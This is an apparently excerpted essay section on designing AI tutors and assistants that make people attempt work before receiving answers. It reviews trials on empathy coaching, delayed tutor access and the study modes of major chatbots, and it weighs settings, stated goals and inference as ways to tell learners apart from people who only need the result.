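The strongest result for an attempt-first design comes from *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 968 participants had three short text conversations with an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Participants wrote every message themselves. Between conversations, some received comments from an AI coach, some watched two videos lasting about a minute and a half in total, some got both, and some got neither.

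The researchers counted how many people improved by more than measurement error could explain.

| Between conversations | People who reliably improved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9% |
| Videos | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 21.6% |
| Both | 26.3% |

The coach improved all six behaviours the researchers measured, such as asking the other person to say more and not giving unwanted advice. The effects ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 standard deviations, well below the 0.98 that Fan's overview gives for most measures. A language model scored the behaviours, though independent human raters also tended to see the improved behaviour as more empathic. The researchers didn't test participants days later or in conversations with real people.

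This trial is relevant to request-writing because participants said they felt empathy but often failed to express it, much as a tenant may know about two ignored phone calls and not mention them. Practice with specific comments helped people put into words what they already had in mind. A coach for requests could work the same way, by letting the tenant write a brief to a plumber and then pointing out what the plumber wouldn't know. The AI tutor for developers' prompts described earlier is similar, but its users' improvement was measured only by their own ratings.

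In Ahmad (2025), *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams*, biology students had to explain each answer and state how confident they were to get AI feedback. Students said they later used these habits in their real exams. That would be a useful gain in self-correction, but the evidence is self-reported.

### When waiting is not the same as trying

A simpler way to make people work first is to delay each hint by perhaps 30 seconds or limit the number of requests per session, as Hamsa Bastani suggests. The chess experiment tested neither idea, and one trial gives a reason to doubt that a delay would help.

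In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had an AI tutor throughout, another could use it only after ten minutes of reading, and a third never had it. All three groups then took the same test without the book or the tutor and earned a small payment for each correct answer.

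Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without it. Students who had to read first scored only 0.13 higher, a gain that could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that reading first would help, but the results don't support this. The 0.21 gap between the two tutor groups favored having the tutor throughout, though it fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066).

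Students who had to wait for the tutor sent a burst of long messages as soon as it appeared, while the others started using it gradually. The delay may have interrupted their reading or left them stuck on a point that a quick explanation would have cleared up. Unlike the attempts Kapur's students made, ten minutes of reading also doesn't require students to produce anything they could compare with the right answer. Similarly, a tenant who waits through a 30-second countdown before receiving a letter hasn't tried to write one.

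The benefits were concentrated among students who knew less at the start and among those who said they were less prone to procrastinate. So immediate help can benefit the people who need it most, as long as they keep working. The tutor explained a text, and students had no task to hand over to it, so the study did not test immediate access to answers.

### The learning modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

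Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer a mode that gives some form of hints before answers: Claude's Learning Mode, ChatGPT's study mode and Gemini's Guided Learning. Maier and colleagues say all three emphasize guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning.

ChatGPT's study mode can ask questions, explain ideas step by step and check the user's understanding, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. It is available on all ChatGPT plans and with every model. At launch, OpenAI said that the mode ran on custom instructions, which could make it inconsistent, and that the company planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

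These product descriptions don't show that people who use study mode can do more on their own afterwards. The closest trial evidence is for the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school, but that tutor had the correct solutions, and students couldn't switch it off in the middle of a problem. Study mode is optional, and a student who tires of its questions can ask for the answer in an ordinary chat. BGR raised this difficulty in the headline *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*.

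In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it says helps them learn and think critically. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. In October, it added flashcards and quizzes, as *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* explains. Parents can control study mode.

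The main independent assessment so far, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, was harsh but not mainly about learning. Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, partly because parents received no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* gives the reviewers' opinions of the product, which can't show whether teenagers learn more with it. That would take a trial in which some students use the mode, others use ordinary ChatGPT, and everyone later works without either.

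### Why friction is hard to keep

A design that works in a trial may fail outside it. Maier and colleagues cite research in which users got around guardrails when an unrestricted assistant was available, and other research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them rely on the system more.

Students exploited help long before chatbots. Researchers call this "gaming the system", and *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) describes it as an extensively studied problem in tutoring software. Students commonly click through the hints until the program reveals the answer, so a design that gives hints before answers can still let them skip the work.

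Companies also have reasons to avoid friction. A tenant who asks for a letter and gets a question can switch to a rival's app, so a company risks losing users if it adds questions and its competitors don't. Training on people's preferences can also discourage models from asking questions.

Giving instant answers isn't always good for business. The chess players who could get answers instantly played fewer games, and many said that using the button made training less rewarding. A company that sells chess lessons, or any other kind of practice, could lose customers by making it too easy. This risk probably doesn't apply to customers who only want a problem solved, such as broken heating, because they aren't looking for a sense of achievement.

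The researchers who found lower persistence after ten minutes with an assistant argue that warnings, settings and advice to users are only a partial fix, and that developers need to build support for long-term ability into the models themselves. The chess players' behavior supports this argument, since they kept using the button even though they believed it was bad for them. The feedback experiment is some evidence against it, because messages changed what the fraction learners asked for while every answer remained available. One difference may be timing, since the fraction learners received a specific reminder just before their next decision, while the chess players had only a general belief.

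### One assistant for the learner and the person who needs access

The designs that leave the most work to beginners also require the most effort from people who type with their eyes. An assistant that serves both groups has to find out which kind of help to give. It could let users choose, ask about their goals, or infer who is trying to learn.

A setting is the easiest of these designs to build. The man with ALS could turn questions off once and never have to answer them again, while a student could turn hints on. A setting fails if people never change the default, or if the student turns hints off the night before a deadline. Letting people choose in advance might help with the second problem. The chess players clicked the button in difficult positions, yet many would have chosen to train without it when they weren't facing one. That choice was hypothetical, so nobody knows how many would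 have kept to it.

Stated goals are more precise, because the same person may want to learn Spanish but not how to write to landlords. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), 98 German ninth-graders chose what they hoped to get from an AI maths tutor before using it. Their eight options included explanations, hints without answers and final solutions. An assistant could remember such a choice for each subject. But people's goals may change within days, and someone can sincerely say they want to learn and still ask for every answer. People may also not know what they are bad at, so a tenant who has never noticed an omission in their own letters won't ask for practice in finding them.

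Inference saves users from stating anything, which matters most to people who type slowly. ChatGPT for Teens already does a simple version of this, using age as a proxy for whether someone is learning. Age is a poor guide because a 40-year-old may be studying for a first accounting exam, and a 16-year-old with ALS may need an assistant that guesses as much as possible. Constantin (2026) points out in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the system also covers only the under-18s it can detect.

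The assistant may learn little more from the request itself, since a beginner, a paralegal and an eye-gaze typist could all send the same three words. Typing speed might separate them, but a slow typist could have a disability, have a broken wrist or be rushing for a bus, and many people would object to an assistant guessing at their medical condition. A wrong guess here is also harder to correct than one about the heating, because a beginner who gets finished letters without comment for a year will not see what kind of help they missed.

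These mistakes would do less harm if the assistant delivered the result first and offered the lesson afterwards. The tenant would get the letter at once, with a line below it listing the facts the assistant had to guess. A tenant who wanted to improve could read the line or ask for practice, and one who needed only the letter could ignore it. The feedback in the fraction experiment and the coaching in the empathy trial also came after people had finished a piece of work, but they had to do or at least attempt that work themselves. People can also skip a lesson that comes afterwards, and students who received AI comments moved straight on in 79% of cases.
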